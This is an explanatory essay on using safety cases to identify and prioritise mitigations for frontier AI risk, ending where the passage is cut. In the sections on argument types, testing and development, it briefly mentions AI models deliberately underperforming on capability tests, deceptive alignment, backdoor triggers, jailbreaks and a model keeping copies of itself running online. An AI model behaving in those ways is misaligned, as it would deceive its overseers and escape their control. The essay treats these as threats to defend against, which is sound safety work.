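# Safety cases as a way to identify and prioritise AI risk mitigations

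## What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. British nuclear operators have had to write them since the 1960s, and the oil, railway and defence industries later adopted the practice. Since 2024, researchers, a government institute and some developers have tried applying the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Typically the developer writes the case before a major decision such as a release, a reviewer looks for flaws in it, and the decision-makers then read it. An assurance case has the same form but can concern any property of a system, such as its security or reliability.

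A safety case can help the developer as well as persuade a regulator. Unlike a list of safeguards, it shows what each safeguard is for. It argues step by step from the safeguards to the conclusion that the system is safe enough, so anyone can remove a safeguard from the argument and see which claim fails without it. That should help the developer decide which safeguards to protect and what to work on next.

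### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be judged true or false. Evidence is what supports it, such as a test result, a measurement, a document or an expert's judgement. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, and writers of safety cases often neglect it. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003), Tim Kelly of the University of York described industrial cases with hundreds of pages of fault analysis but little explanation of how it related to safety, so readers had to guess at the reasoning. Kelly wrote that argument without evidence is unfounded and evidence without argument is unexplained. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation similarly advises its inspectors in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) that evidence has no value until it is properly linked to a claim.

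A small invented case shows how the parts fit together. A company wants an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to work on the software behind its customer database. The worry is that the agent will destroy customer records for good. The company therefore sets out to establish this top claim:

*During one year of work on this software, the agent will cause a permanent loss of customer records with a probability below 1 in 500.*

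The wording specifies the system, the setting, the period and the standard. These details matter because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong setting (Kelly's example is a house brick) and nothing is perfectly safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) treats the standard and the setting as separate parts of a case, called "objectives" and "scope". It also requires the top claim to describe an outcome. "We tested the system with the best available methods" describes a process, and a system can go through a good process and still be dangerous.

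The company can think of two threat pathways, that is, specific sequences of events that end in the harm. The agent might delete records directly, or it might write faulty code that destroys them once the code is running. Each pathway gets a sub-claim, a claim that supports the one above it:

- **Sub-claim A:** the agent cannot delete or alter live records itself. The mitigation is an account that can read the database but not change it. For evidence, the company has an audit of the account's permissions and a test in which engineers told the agent to delete records and every attempt failed.
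- **Sub-claim B:** of the record-destroying faults in the agent's code, fewer than 1 in 50 reach the live system. The mitigation is an engineer who reviews each change before it goes live. For evidence, the company planted 200 such faults in a trial, and its reviewers caught 197.

Sub-claims A and B establish the top claim only if no third pathway exists. That condition is a side-claim, a claim that justifies a step of the argument. Suppose a reviewer learns that the agent also tidies the folder where the company keeps its backups. An ordinary disk failure could then become a permanent loss. The reviewer now has a defeater, a specific doubt that would undermine the argument if correct.

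If the company had published only a list of safeguards (the restricted account, code review, staff training, a log of the agent's actions, and an instruction telling the agent to take care with customer data), readers could not tell which ones the top claim depends on. In the argument, the top claim loses its support if either the restricted account or code review fails. Staff training, the log and the instruction do not appear in the argument. Perhaps the company forgot a claim that they support. Otherwise, it could drop all three without weakening this safety case.

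### Hazard, risk and what remains

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as faulty code running next to customer records. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. In international civil aviation, regulators grade likelihood and severity on five-step scales and accept only a low likelihood for the worst outcomes. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) recommend the same principle for AI in *Safety Cases*. For a model open to the public, the relevant measure is often uplift, the increase in expected harm compared with a world where the model was not available.

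A mitigation is anything that makes a harm less likely or less severe, whether it acts during training, in deployment or outside the system. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the mitigations are in place, and a safety case's top claim is usually about this risk.

With one more assumption, the database example has enough numbers for a rough estimate of the risk. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 changes a year and 1 in 10,000 contains a fault that destroys records. Without code review, the company should expect 0.1 such faults a year in the live system, or one every ten years, which is fifty times the limit in the top claim. Reviewers missed 3 of the 200 planted faults, or 1.5%. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.015 gives a residual risk of 0.0015 a year, or about 1 in 670, which is below the limit of 1 in 500.

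So the top claim holds, though narrowly. However, 200 faults is a small sample, and the reviewers' true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 4%, which would put the residual risk at 1 in 250 and make the top claim false. This is why writers on safety cases distinguish risk from confidence, which is the degree of belief that a claim is true. The company's estimate of the risk is low, but its confidence that the risk is below 1 in 500 should be only moderate.

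### Reading a diagram

Long arguments are hard to follow in prose, so engineers often draw them as a tree with the top claim at the top. The safety-engineering firm Adelard developed one of the two common notations, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which has separate types of node for claims, arguments and evidence. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* makes the argument node optional, so an author may connect a claim directly to its sub-claims when the reasoning is obvious.

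Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, has more symbols. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body of practitioners, maintains the definitions in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The table shows the parts of the database example in both notations.

| Part of the example | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim and sub-claims | Claim | Goal (rectangle) |
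| "Argue over each pathway to permanent loss" | Argument | Strategy (parallelogram) |
| The audit, the deletion test, the planted-fault trial | Evidence | Solution (circle) |
| "No third pathway exists", if nobody has yet backed it up | Text attached to the argument | Assumption (oval marked A) |
| Which software and which version of the agent | Text attached to the claim | Context (rounded box) |

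In GSN, a line with a solid arrowhead means "supported by". It runs down from a claim to whatever supports it, so the reader follows the arrows from conclusion to evidence. A line with a hollow arrowhead points sideways to context, an assumption or a justification. A small hollow diamond under a rectangle marks a claim that the author has not yet developed.

That diamond helps with planning because it shows where work remains. CAE can do the same. The Office for Nuclear Regulation notes that an author can describe the evidence a claim will need before anyone has produced it, and that missing claims or thin evidence then show up as gaps.

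Neither notation has a symbol for a mitigation. Code review appears in the diagram only in the wording of sub-claim B or in the evidence beneath it, and a claim like "the agent's code is safe" hides the safeguard from the reader. Whether a diagram helps readers find the important mitigations therefore depends a good deal on how specifically its author words the claims.

The SCSC standard acknowledges that drawing an argument does not make it true. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the English judge who led the inquiry into a fatal fire on a military aircraft, warned that an author who starts from the goal "this equipment is safe" can easily end up proving it whatever the facts. He had seen GSN drawings yards long, and he wanted the military to call safety cases "Risk Cases" instead.

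### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety case concerns one system, whereas a safety framework is a developer's standing policy, covering all its frontier models, on which capabilities require which safeguards. A developer can use a safety case to show that a particular model complies with the framework. Buhl and colleagues argue that compliance alone is not enough. If a framework permits release below a certain score on a test of dangerous capabilities, the case also has to explain why a model below that score is safe enough to release.

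A developer publishes a system card alongside a model to describe its training, test results and known behaviour. The card may contain most of the evidence a safety case would need, but it generally lacks a top claim and the reasoning that links the evidence to that claim. Without these, a reader cannot tell which test results the decision to release the model depended on.

The closest thing to a safety case is a risk report, in which a developer assesses how much risk a model poses without having to argue that the risk falls below a level set in advance. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* a risk report for that reason. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, added that in older industries the term "safety case" suggests methods that rest on decades of failure statistics, which AI developers do not have.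 The distinction is thin, since the title of that talk still calls the report a safety case. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 is also structured much like a safety case, with numbered claims about the model, then the company's mitigations and their limitations, then an assessment of the risk by individual pathway. Readers can learn most of the same things about mitigations from a report like this, but not whether the mitigations are sufficient, because that requires a standard to measure against.

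### From British reactors to AI

A fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to NEI Magazine's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of AI safety cases, dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965. That year, Parliament passed the Act under which nuclear sites are still licensed. One of the licence conditions requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

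Chemical plants came under a similar duty in 1984 and offshore oil platforms after 1988, both following disasters. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) compares practice in six British industries, of which carmaking was the newest to the idea.

Safety cases spread partly because of accidents and partly because British regulators changed how they wrote their rules. The safety regulator Peter Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, illustrates the older style with a 1965 regulation for power presses, which forbade anyone to use a press after its tools had been set until an appointed person had tested every safety device on it. A goal-setting rule, by contrast, might require only that dangerous machinery be securely fenced, and leave the method to the factory. Under such rules, the operator has to show that its chosen method meets the goal, and it does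 so in its safety case.

The same reasoning appeals to people who work on AI, because the technology changes too fast for a regulator to prescribe particular safeguards. Clymer and colleagues published an early and detailed framework in March 2024. They define a safety case for AI as a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a specific setting, with a probability below a threshold such as 0.1%. They group the possible arguments by whether the system is incapable of the harm, contained, trustworthy, or judged safe by credible AI advisers. Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published a paper that October on how companies and regulators might use safety cases. Their illustrative sketch sets a far stricter threshold, requiring that the system have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths.

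A third early contribution, *Safety cases at AISI* from the British government's AI Security Institute, announced a programme of "sketches", which are partial safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed in 2024, based where necessary on guesses about future evidence. Templates for developers to fill in soon followed. One of them, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), uses CAE to set out an argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability.

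Engineers in older industries can often calculate how a component will behave. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that the inner workings of AI models are opaque, so the evidence has to come from testing what the models do. The institute's researchers said in 2024 that nobody could yet write a full case for much more capable models. They wanted to start anyway, partly because working out what evidence each mitigation would need shows where more research is required.

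## From a safety claim to a list of mitigations

To turn a safety claim into a list of mitigations, a developer works down from the claim. It first defines the system, the setting and the top claim, then lists the threat pathways and breaks each one into smaller claims until every claim rests on a mitigation or a piece of evidence. If the developer leaves something out early on, such as a pathway or a whole stage of development, the analysis will produce no mitigations for it, so early decisions about scope and wording matter more than they appear to.

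### Fixing the system and its setting

The first of the six steps in Clymer and colleagues' framework is to describe everything the developer wants to deploy. That means the models, the surrounding software, the people who review flagged outputs, and the procedures for restricting or withdrawing the models. A broad definition helps because many safeguards are outside the model. If the database company defined its system as the AI agent alone, it would have to argue that the agent was safe without the restricted account or code review.

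Next, the developer states its assumptions about the setting. Some of these are unrelated to the model's behavior and need their own mitigations. One is that outsiders will not steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief could run the model without the developer's restrictions, so an argument that relies on those restrictions also relies on the developer's cybersecurity. Clymer and colleagues suggest that outside auditors test this assumption by attacking the developer's systems.

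Buhl and colleagues say the scope should also state how long the case stays valid and which later changes it covers. They warn that a broad setting is hard to defend because people can use a general-purpose model in too many ways for the developer to assess each one. As models become more capable, developers may have to write cases for particular applications instead. A case for an open model needs more foresight about future risks, because nobody can effectively withdraw a model once its weights are public.

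Developers also have to decide whether to write the case for a model or for the whole product that contains it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) argues for the whole product. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, meaning that the case should weigh safety against other values such as privacy, connect the technical claims to the social and ethical ones, and follow established safety practice. The paper's outline links four arguments about the ethics of using the AI, the safety of the wider system, any model built for a specific purpose, and any general-purpose model.

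One of their examples is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. The clinical hazard is that the system might recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. One technical mitigation is to penalise the model for such recommendations during training. A developer who looked only at the model's average performance could easily miss the need for it.

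The main reason to write a safety case for the model alone is that its maker doesn't know all the products that others will build with it. A model-only case can still cover dangers that arise in almost any product, such as help with making weapons. It will miss safeguards specific to one product, like a backup system or a doctor's approval, so the company that builds the product needs its own case, which includes the model's.

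### Wording the top claim

The top claim has to specify which harms it covers. Clymer and colleagues limit theirs to catastrophes, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that such limits are hard to apply consistently. Engineers recognise a badly specified goal as a hazard, but it's unclear whether the claim would cover it before the expected damage reached billions of dollars. Smaller harms, such as the psychological effects of a chatbot that flatters its users, are excluded. A developer may have good reasons to concentrate on catastrophes, but it will then need another process to find mitigations for other harms.

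The claim can be absolute, meaning that the system is acceptably safe for its purpose, or comparative, meaning that it is at least as safe as something else, such as the previous version or a person doing the same job. Makers of self-driving cars often compare their cars with human drivers. Comparative claims are easier to test, and they don't require the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable in absolute terms.

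The weakness of comparative claims is that they depend on the baseline. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that comparative claims often relied on a baseline without establishing whether it was safe. Small increases in risk can also add up. If a developer counts each new version as "no worse" when it is at most 5% riskier than the last, the risk could be 63% higher after ten versions, even though every version passed its comparison. Comparing two versions also won't reveal a missing safeguard if both lack it.

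The other choice is whether to state the claim as yes-or-no or as a probability. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans and colleagues chose a yes-or-no claim, that the system poses no unacceptable risk. They thought nobody could yet reliably connect test results to a numerical limit, and that a number would suggest more rigour than the methods had. They list this choice as a limitation, because developers will be more confident in some claims than in others. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) addresses this difficulty for the top claim. Clymer and colleagues prefer a probability limit.

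A numerical limit is useful for listing mitigations because the developer can divide it among the pathways. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and five separate pathways each carry a risk of 0.03%. Every pathway is below the limit, but together they come to about 0.15%, so the developer knows it needs more mitigation and roughly how much. With yes-or-no claims, several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one without anyone noticing. Goemans and colleagues address this by adding a side-claim that the total risk is acceptable, which the developer must then support.

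Buhl and colleagues describe a compromise, common in other industries, that sets two risk limits instead of one. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable, and risks below the lower limit need no further work. For risks between the two, the operator must adopt every reasonable mitigation until the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". This may be the most useful form for a developer that wants a list of mitigations, because the developer has to keep looking for safeguards after the main ones work.

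### Listing the threat pathways

The developer now replaces "will not cause a catastrophe" with specific outcomes it must prevent, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers. Older industries have methods for this step, such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. Clymer and colleagues modelled their framework on this method.

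The developer divides the deployment into subsystems, for instance an agent together with a filter that checks its outputs. They look for harm each subsystem could cause alone, then for harm that several could cause together, which is easier to overlook. For example, if AI systems ran parts of hospitals and power grids, shutting them all down at once would itself be dangerous. One mitigation is a way to run these services without the AI, which nobody would find by studying one agent at a time.

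The size of the deployment also matters. If each of *n* subsystems has an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100 subsystems at 1% each, that is 63%. Clymer and colleagues consider this formula unrealistic, partly because a developer would react to failed attempts. If the developer withdraws all its systems the first time it catches a serious attempt, a catastrophe happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If *s* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and *c* the probability that the developer catches it, the risk is *s* / (*s* + *c*), provided there are enough attempts for one to succeed or be caught.

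Suppose, for illustration, that each subsystem makes one attempt, with a 1% chance of success and a 49% chance that the developer catches it. A firm policy of withdrawing the systems cuts the risk from 63% to 2%, so it is a major mitigation even though it doesn't change the model. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but an AI system might learn from attempts that went unnoticed. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest giving it some practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds.

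### Four types of argument

For each pathway, the developer has to argue that the harm is unlikely. Clymer and colleagues describe four types of argument, and the developer's choice among them largely determines the mitigations. The table applies the four types to the risk that the database agent deletes customer records.

| Type | Claim in the database example | Mitigations it calls for |
|---|---|---|
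| Inability | The agent lacks the skill to delete records, whatever access it has | Few, apart from a wide safety margin and repeated testing |
| Control | The agent has the skill, but its restrictions prevent deletion | Limited access, isolation, filters, secure weights |
| Trustworthiness | The agent could delete records but reliably won't | Safety training, staged release, redundant safeguards, secure weights |
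| Deference | Credible AI advisers have judged the agent safe | Checks on the advisers' honesty and competence |

An inability argument needs the fewest safeguards, since a thief gains little by stealing a model that can't do harm. But the model has to remain incapable for as long as the case is valid. Users may build better software around it, and the developer's red team (people appointed to look for ways to misuse the system) won't think of every improvement. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. If it fails those too, the developer has some margin for improvements the red team missed.

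In a control argument, the developer assumes that some users or models will try their best to cause harm. A red team then tries to get past the restrictions to find out which ones hold. Some control arguments also rely on oversight, in which people or other AI models watch a system's work and step in when they see a problem.

Trustworthiness is harder to establish because a model that behaves well in tests may still fail on rare inputs or in conditions the tests didn't cover. A staged release helps with new conditions because the developer can watch for problems while widening access. For rare failures, Clymer and colleagues borrow an idea from car design. A brake cable may snap in a small fraction of cars, so designers fit independent brakes, and several must fail together to cause a crash. An AI developer can likewise use several safeguards, then list the reasons they might all fail at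 once.

The developer can derive mitigations from this list. Models that learned from similar data may make the same mistakes, so the developer can train them on different data. A single jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, might defeat every safeguard, so the developer can lock a user's account for longer after each failed attempt. Someone might plant a hidden trigger in the training data, so the developer can filter the data and tighten internal security. The hardest remaining case is a model that behaves well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought ruling this out for advanced systems would probably take new research.

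Deference is for systems that have become too complex for people to assess unaided. The developer would still need a trustworthiness argument for the AI advisers, so the difficulties above would apply to them too.

### Breaking down a claim about hacking

The template by Goemans and colleagues gives a full breakdown of an inability argument. Its main claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This claim is one branch of a hypothetical larger case that also covers weapons and loss of control.

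The developer first splits the claim into conventional and novel attacks. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is someone without technical expertise who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The sub-claim is that the AI can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer needs to test at least the easiest risk models, because an AI that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

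Testing the model on real infrastructure is out of the question, so the developer uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. Several side-claims justify the substitution:

- The exercises have to predict success in real attacks.
- The pass mark has to separate a novice's performance from an apprentice's, which ideally means testing people who work without the AI.
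- The testers have to get the model's best performance out of it. They could fail through poor prompting or weak tools, or because the model deliberately underperforms.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) gives some evidence about that last claim, since it often reveals abilities that prompting alone does not.

So far the breakdown has produced a list of tests and almost no mitigations. The mitigations come from the defeaters. The developer may be tempted to pick exercises that its model fails, so the template calls for outside validation of the choice. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the developer should consult national cybersecurity authorities. Attackers may have better training data than the testers or know of improvements that the testers don't, so the developer should set the pass mark conservatively.

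Novel attacks need different treatment because nobody can design a test for an attack nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues support this branch with evidence that the developer will monitor for new kinds of attack, will revise the safety case if it finds one, and has an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. All three are mitigations that operate after release, so this half of the template depends on safeguards even though the template is an inability argument.

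This is also its weakest step. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, give the claim as "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" and object that evidence supports it directly, with no argument in between. CAE allows an author to skip the argument when the reasoning is obvious, but here it isn't. Monitoring and an emergency procedure show at most that the developer would notice a new attack and stop it before the harm became unacceptable, not that there is no risk. Even that holds only if the developer can act faster than the harm spreads.

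Goemans and colleagues raise this problem as a defeater, along with developers' strong commercial reasons not to shut a model down. They leave both for whoever writes a full case to answer. A developer might set a maximum response time and rehearse it, and give the power to withdraw the model to someone whose pay doesn't depend on sales. Neither measure would be on the list of mitigations if the argument had stopped at "we monitor for new attacks".

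### When inability arguments stop working

If the next version of the model scores above the pass mark, the claim about conventional attacks fails, and the template includes no safeguards to support it instead. An inability argument that is strong for a weak model can therefore fail after a single high test score.

Tests of more capable models will tend to find dangerous capabilities. Clymer and colleagues rate these tests as practical and potentially strong evidence, but they don't expect inability arguments to work for highly capable systems. An AI able to automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous abilities, such as earning enough money to keep copies of itself running on the internet. Useful and dangerous skills also overlap. An AI that is good at finding flaws in software can help both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.

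The developer can keep much of the old case, including its list of attackers, methods and targets, but it has to reword the claims under them. For example, "the model cannot help a novice attack a power grid" becomes "a novice cannot get the model's help to attack a power grid". The mitigations now include refusal training, filters, limits on access and secure weights, and the developer tests these safeguards instead of the model.

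Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability arguments, then on control, then on trustworthiness and eventually on deference. Buhl and colleagues also think that inability arguments will lose their central place, and they are uneasy about the replacements. In 2024 they noted that people had easily got around safeguards such as refusal training, and that there were no well-established methods for supporting the other types of argument. Developers will also turn to the replacements when their models are more dangerous, so they have good reason to build and test the safeguards while an inability argument still holds.

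### Choices made before release

Inability and control arguments mostly begin with a finished model. Feakins and colleagues regard this as the main fault of AI safety cases. They compare AI with aerospace, where engineers consider an aircraft safe because of the design decisions they made throughout development, and test flights are only part of the argument. An AI developer that argues only from tests at release is saying that it looked for problems and found none.

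A developer who starts a safety case from the finished model will think of filters, access rules and monitoring, but is less likely to think of changing the training data or avoiding a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. By the time the case shows a need for such measures, they may be too expensive to adopt.

Feakins and colleagues recommend the order of measures that safety engineers already use. The developer first tries to eliminate the hazard. If it can't, it reduces the likelihood or severity of the harm. It then records the remaining risk, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. In British practice, the owner can stop reducing the risk when the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

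Their main example is a model that can help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

1. The ability comes from the training data. Because the data are so vast, the developer can't remove the hazard completely.
2. To reduce the risk, the developer trains the model on human ratings of its answers, so that it learns to turn down harmful requests. This training is imperfect.
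3. To reduce the remaining risk, the developer adds deliberative alignment, a method that trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.

The risk owner may also have to accept that training on human ratings can make a model more likely to flatter its users.

The example shows how the order works, but its list of mitigations is limited. Steps 2 and 3 both act on the model's willingness to answer, so one jailbreak might defeat both. Following Clymer and colleagues' advice about safeguards that fail together, a developer would add a safeguard outside the model, such as a filter on its outputs. The first step also deserves more effort than the example gives it, because removing most of the dangerous documents from the training data could still reduce the risk even if a developer can't remove them all.

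Feakins and colleagues apply the method in a GSN case study. The top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazardous events beneath it are the weapons risk and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing different ones. For each event, they divide the mitigations into development, deployment and post-deployment, with evidence under each. The evidence comes from published research rather than from one real system, so the case study illustrates the layout but does not show that any particular set of mitigations is enough.

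The same division is a quick way to check other cases. The table applies it to the hacking template and adds measures suggested in other works.

| Stage | Mitigations in the hacking template | Possible additions |
|---|---|---|
| Development | None | Filtering training data and training the model to refuse (Buhl and colleagues) |
| Deployment | Conservative pass marks, outside validation of the tests | Filters on inputs and outputs, secure weights (Clymer and colleagues) |
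| Post-deployment | Monitoring for new attacks, revision of the case, emergency withdrawal | Tracking how often the model's refusals work in real use (Buhl and colleagues) |

The first row is empty partly by design, because an inability argument is about what a model can do without safeguards. A developer who wanted to keep the next model below the pass mark would have to act during development, but nothing in the template would prompt them to.

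The critique applies better to the worked examples than to the general guidance on AI safety cases. Buhl and colleagues recommend sketching the argument while the model is still in development, and using the sketch to choose safeguards and find gaps. The AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a safety case as an argument about a particular "training or deployment context". When it presented the hacking template, AISI added that a full case would also cover the organisation's safety culture and staff training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of this literature mentions development, but they find little detail in it. They seem to be right, since advice to think about training data early does not show how the argument would go, as a worked example would.

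### Checking the list for gaps

Even a careful breakdown can miss a mitigation. Lee and colleagues' classification of claims and evidence can serve as a checklist, although they designed it mainly to help people write and reuse safety cases.

The most useful claims here are those about limits on what a system can do. Some limits come from the design around the model, which determines what physical equipment it can operate, what data and networks it can reach, what tools it can use, and what kinds of input and output it handles. Others are intrinsic to the model, such as not knowing something or not having goals that persist beyond a session. For each pathway, the developer can check which of these limits it has set.

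In the database example, the company had limited the agent's access to live records but not its tools, so the agent ended up tidying the folder with the backups. Allowing the agent to use only approved tools, with the backup folder out of reach, would have closed the pathway that the reviewer found.

It also helps to distinguish limits built into a model from those added around it. A user sees little difference between a model that refuses a request and a filter that blocks it. But if someone steals the weights, the copy keeps its refusals, at least until someone trains them away, and runs without the filter. A developer who lists both as "refuses harmful requests" may miss this difference.

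Lee and colleagues also describe claims that a system is safe only within tested limits and switches to a safe state outside them. To support such a claim, the developer needs a way to detect that the system has left its limits and a fallback, such as halting or handing over to a person. A safety case that states the limits but lacks the detection method or the fallback is missing at least one mitigation.

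They sort evidence into seven families: tests and user studies, comparisons with other systems, mathematical models of risk, expert judgement, formal proofs, records from real use, and studies of a model's inner workings. A case doesn't need all seven, and the database company could manage without a formal proof. But a gap can point to a missing safeguard. If a case has no records from real use a year after release, perhaps nobody is monitoring the system. This gap is common, since at most a tenth of the 112 studies linked their claims to monitoring in operation and to decisions based on it.

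The database company's evidence has the same gap, because it consists of an audit and two trials that all took place before the agent started work. Monthly records of the faults that reviewers catch would show whether 1 in 10,000 is still a realistic rate. Regularly practising restoring records from the backups would show whether a deletion has to be permanent.

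## Finding the mitigations an argument depends on

Once a developer has listed its mitigations, it needs to know which are load-bearing, meaning that their failure would leave the top claim unsupported. A reader can pick these out by eye in the database example, but a case with hundreds of claims requires a method. The simplest is to mark up a copy of the diagram by hand. The most elaborate methods assign a probability to every claim, and engineers disagree about how far to trust the results.

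### How much a mitigation helps, and how sure anyone is

People often rate a mitigation as "strong" without saying whether they mean that it lowers the risk a lot or that they are sure it works. In the database example, code review lowers the expected number of record-destroying faults from 0.1 a year to 0.0015. That is a large effect, but the company has only moderate confidence in it because it tested its reviewers on just 200 faults. If the company also ran a scanner that caught one rare type of fault every time, it could be almost certain of the scanner's effect, but that effect would be tiny. A single scale might rate both mitigations "medium", even though the company would learn a lot by testing its reviewers further and almost nothing by testing the scanner.

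The size of an effect and the confidence in it can still go into one estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give this formula:

*R* = *P* × *R*(right) + (1 − *P*) × *R*(wrong)

Here *P* is the confidence that the argument is correct, *R*(right) is the risk if it is, and *R*(wrong) the risk if it isn't. Suppose the database company is 95% confident in its argument about code review. If being wrong would mean that reviewers catch nothing, the risk is 0.95 × 0.0015 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.0064 a year, about three times the limit of 1 in 500. If being wrong would only mean that reviewers miss 4% of faults, the risk is about 0.0016, and the top claim still holds. The company therefore has to estimate how many faults reviewers would miss if the argument is wrong, as well as how likely it is to be wrong.

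### Removing one mitigation

The easiest way to test whether an argument depends on a mitigation is to remove the mitigation and every claim that rests on it, then check whether the top-level claim is still supported. Bloomfield and Rushby apply a strict version of this test in Assurance 2.0, their method for building and checking assurance cases. If an unresolved doubt leaves one claim unsupported, they treat every claim above it as unsupported too.

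The removal test takes minutes and needs no numbers, but if the argument needs all its claims, the test marks everything on the diagram as essential without ranking it. It can also miss safeguards that back each other up. When either of two filters would be enough, removing one doesn't undermine the claim, so the test marks neither as essential. The developer should therefore also test removing safeguards in pairs, starting with pairs that share a supplier, a design or a team.

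A developer with rough numbers can learn more from the test. In a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) distinguished a feature's importance for keeping risk at its present level from its importance for lowering risk further. In the database example, suppose that the agent would wipe live records by mistake once in 50 years without the restricted account, and that the account stops all but 1 in 1,000 of these mistakes. The total risk from both pathways is then 0.00152 a year.

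| Mitigation | Yearly risk without it | Yearly risk if it worked perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted account | 0.0215 (14 times higher) | 0.0015 (1% lower) |
| Code review | 0.1 (66 times higher) | 0.00002 (99% lower) |

The company has to protect both mitigations, because losing either would break the top claim, but only code review is worth improving. A team that looked only at the middle column might spend months improving an account that already works well enough.

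Nuclear engineers still don't rely on such figures alone. NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* warns that different measures give different insights, and leaves the final sorting of a plant's components to an expert panel.

### Counting pathways

A mitigation that helps on several threat pathways deserves more attention than one that helps on a single pathway. To find the first kind, the developer can draw a grid with threat pathways as columns and mitigations as rows, and mark where each mitigation helps. Securing model weights will usually help on many pathways, since control and trustworthiness arguments both depend on it.

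In the database example, a backup that the agent can't reach would prevent a permanent loss whether the agent deleted the records, wrote a faulty program or happened to be running when a disk failed. No other mitigation helps on all three pathways, yet the company didn't mention backups in its original argument.

The grid should also have rows for things that several mitigations need but that aren't mitigations themselves. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and colleagues give the example of a developer that promises to detect new kinds of cyberattack, revise its safety case and take the AI offline. The same budget, staff and research may support all three commitments, in which case one round of layoffs could weaken them all.

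A plain count treats every pathway as equally important, which is rarely true. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system in which 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else. Confidence in the safeguards for these parts is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, so the average weighted by share of risk is 90.5%. Raising confidence by five points for the part with 10% of the risk would raise this average by only half a point, while the same increase for the part with 60% would raise it by three.

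### Varying one number

The next method measures how much the top claim changes when one input varies and the others stay fixed. The developer picks a plausible range for each input and recalculates. The ranges in this table are invented, except for the 4% miss rate that the reviewers could not rule out in their trial.

| Input | Value used | Plausible range | Yearly risk across the range | Top claim fails beyond |
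|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults that reviewers miss | 1.5% | 0.5% to 4% | 0.0005 to 0.004 | 2% |
| Changes with a record-destroying fault | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 0.00075 to 0.0075 | 1 in 7,500 |
| Changes per year | 1,000 | 800 to 1,200 | 0.0012 to 0.0018 | 1,333 |

The agent's fault rate has the largest effect, but the company has only assumed a value for it. The evidence the company needs most is therefore monthly records of the faults that reviewers catch.

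The last column is often more useful than the ranges. People may struggle to say exactly how many faults an agent will produce, but they can usually say whether a rate of 1 in 7,500 instead of 1 in 10,000 would surprise them, and in this case it shouldn't.

### When every claim has to hold

The same exercise works on confidence, if the developer has a rule for combining confidence in the sub-claims into confidence in the claim above them. Barrett and colleagues tried two such rules on part of the hacking template, the argument that a developer would notice a new kind of AI-enabled attack and respond in time. They expanded this argument into the claim that the developer will take the AI offline within seven days. For this claim to hold, monitoring must detect the attack within one day, the developer must revise its safety case within the next five days, and it must then shut the system down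 within one day.

The simpler rule is to multiply. If *W* is the side-claim that the steps are enough, and *S*₁ to *S*ₙ are the sub-claims, then:

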